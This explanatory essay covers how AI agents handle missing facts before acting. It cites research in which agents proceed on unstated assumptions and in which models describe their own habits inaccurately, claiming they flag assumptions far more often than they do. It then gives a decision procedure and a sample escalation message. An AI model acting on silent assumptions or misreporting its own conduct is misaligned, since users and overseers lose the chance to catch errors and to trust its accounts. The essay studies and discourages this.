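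| Category | What the agent does | A trip plan for a user who hasn't mentioned a car |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Requests the fact before it provides anything that depends on it | Asks about the car and waits |
| Proceeds and asks | Provides the work and asks at the same time | Sends a plan that needs a car and asks whether the user has one |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Provides the work and identifies what it assumed | Sends the plan with a note that it assumes a car |
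| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Treats the unsupported fact as established | Sends the plan without a note |
| Omits dependent content | Leaves out what depends on the fact, without asking or explaining | Leaves out how to get around |

Song and colleagues give the example of a traveler who relies on public transport and books accommodation before discovering that the plan requires driving. In their tests, GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models often did not.

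Agents flag assumptions less often than their own descriptions suggest. When the researchers asked 14 of the models how they typically respond to missing information, "proceeds with flagged assumptions" was the most common answer, at 62.1%. On the tasks, those models proceeded with flagged assumptions in an average of 35.5% of the relevant runs. Watching an agent work is therefore a better way to learn how it handles missing facts than asking it.

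Changing the habit may also be difficult. The researchers told two Gemma models to respond to missing information in the way each normally used least. The larger model's use of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of runs, and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. Telling them to use decorative symbols throughout raised that behavior to more than 96% in both. The least-used response may not have been flagging an assumption, though, so this test doesn't show how well directly telling a model to flag assumptions would work.

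The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Across all 23 behaviors, the labeling model matched the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of cases, while pairs of annotators agreed in only about 63%. Large differences between model families are therefore more reliable than small ones.

These tasks were also unusually well suited to stating assumptions. The agents could search the web, run code and talk to the user, but they mainly produced plans, advice and documents, so the user could read "this assumes you have a car" before booking anything. If an agent books the hotel itself and then mentions the assumption, the user learns of it too late to object before the booking is made.

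A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an assumption is right 90% of the time and a mistake costs 20 if nobody catches it. Left unstated, the assumption has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the agent states it, and the user catches 70% of mistakes in time to fix them at a cost of 2, the expected cost is:

0.1 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20) = 0.74

If asking a question counts as a loss of 5, both figures are lower than that, and the one-sentence statement removes more than half of the risk. But if the mistake is an irreversible deletion with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100 with or without the statement, because reading it afterward can't restore what was deleted.

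Acting on a stated assumption is acceptable if the user will see the statement before the assumption can do much damage and either the agent or the user can easily reverse the result. The statement should be specific enough for the user to check and correct, such as "I assumed the party is on June 12" rather than "some details may be inaccurate." An agent also shouldn't assume a fact that it could confirm with one quick read, since that leaves the checking to the user. And it shouldn't assume permission to touch other people's property, because the user may have no right to grant it.

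### A decision procedure

These conditions suggest an order for an agent's decisions before a write:

1. Establish that the task covers the action. If this is unclear, look for a record of permission in places the agent may already read. If there is none, ask someone who can grant it.
2. Identify the missing fact and the result that would change the action. If no result would, skip both the read and the question.
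3. Use what the person has already stated. If the fact could also come from a permitted, harmless and trustworthy read, compare the costs of looking and asking, and start with the cheaper one.
4. If the fact is still missing and the action is easy to reverse, go ahead on a stated assumption.
5. If the action is hard to reverse, ask. If nobody can answer, hold back and explain why.

The steps still require a lot of judgment, including in estimating the probabilities for the cost comparison. But they stop an agent from treating a failed search as permission to continue. They work differently in each of the following cases.

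A user asks an agent to correct the date of the summer party in a draft newsletter. The agent checks the company calendar, which takes a second, and finds the party on June 12 and a rain date on June 19. The newsletter probably needs the main date, and the user can easily change it, so the agent writes June 12 and mentions the rain date in its reply. If the user also asks it to send the newsletter to 3,000 customers, the agent should make the edit but ask about the date before sending, because it can't recall the emails.

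A user asks an agent to permanently delete the old project folder from a shared server. The agent finds no open files in the folder and no scheduled jobs that use it, but the backup server rejects its login. The agent shouldn't look for another password, and it still doesn't know whether a copy of the folder exists, so it asks the user.

If the user replies "go ahead", the agent has permission, at least for the user's own files, but a backup is no more likely to exist than before. The agent can look for one, but finding it wouldn't give the agent permission. The user can accept the risk of losing their own work, but if the folder also holds a colleague's drafts, the agent needs to hear from the colleague too.

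Looking first helps little when the agent can't observe the state it needs to know. Suppose a manager asks an agent to shut down an old data feed if no outside company still uses it. The agent can't see other companies' systems, so its best available evidence is its own server's request logs, which cover the last 30 days and show no activity. Suppose also that, before the agent checks, there is a 5% chance that a partner collects data from the feed once every three months. A 30-day log would miss about two thirds of such partners, so the empty log reduces the chance only to about 3.4%.

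BLACKSWAN's rule for unresolved suspicions would allow the shutdown. Under the procedure above, the agent instead treats the unknown fact as a reason not to proceed, because a partner could lose a quarter's data before anyone noticed. The manager may not know the answer either, and the agent may not have permission to write to outside companies. The agent should therefore leave the feed running, which usually costs little for another week, and suggest that the manager contact the partners.

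### What a useful escalation contains

When an agent does stop for a person, its message should cover what it checked, what remains unknown, and the choice the person has to make. For the old project folder, the message might read:

> You asked me to delete the old project folder on the shared server. At 14:10 I found no open files in it and no scheduled job on this server that uses it. I couldn't log in to the backup server, so I don't know whether a copy exists. I couldn't undo a deletion. Should I delete the folder now, leave it until someone has checked the backup, or move it to the trash for 30 days, which won't free any disk space yet? I'll leave it alone until you reply.

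The agent reports what it observed, where, and when. It doesn't claim that nobody is using the folder, since its checks could have missed a program on another machine. A user who knows of such a program can tell the agent about it. The checks also go out of date, so if the user replies the next morning, the agent should repeat them before it deletes anything.

The message also describes what each option would lead to and what will happen if no one replies, which makes it quick to answer. The user can also easily forward it to whoever runs the backup server, who may be the only person who knows whether a copy exists.

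An agent could have sent a much shorter message: "Is it OK to delete the old project folder?" The user might well assume the agent had checked for a backup and say yes. The agent might then assume the user knew there was one and delete the folder.
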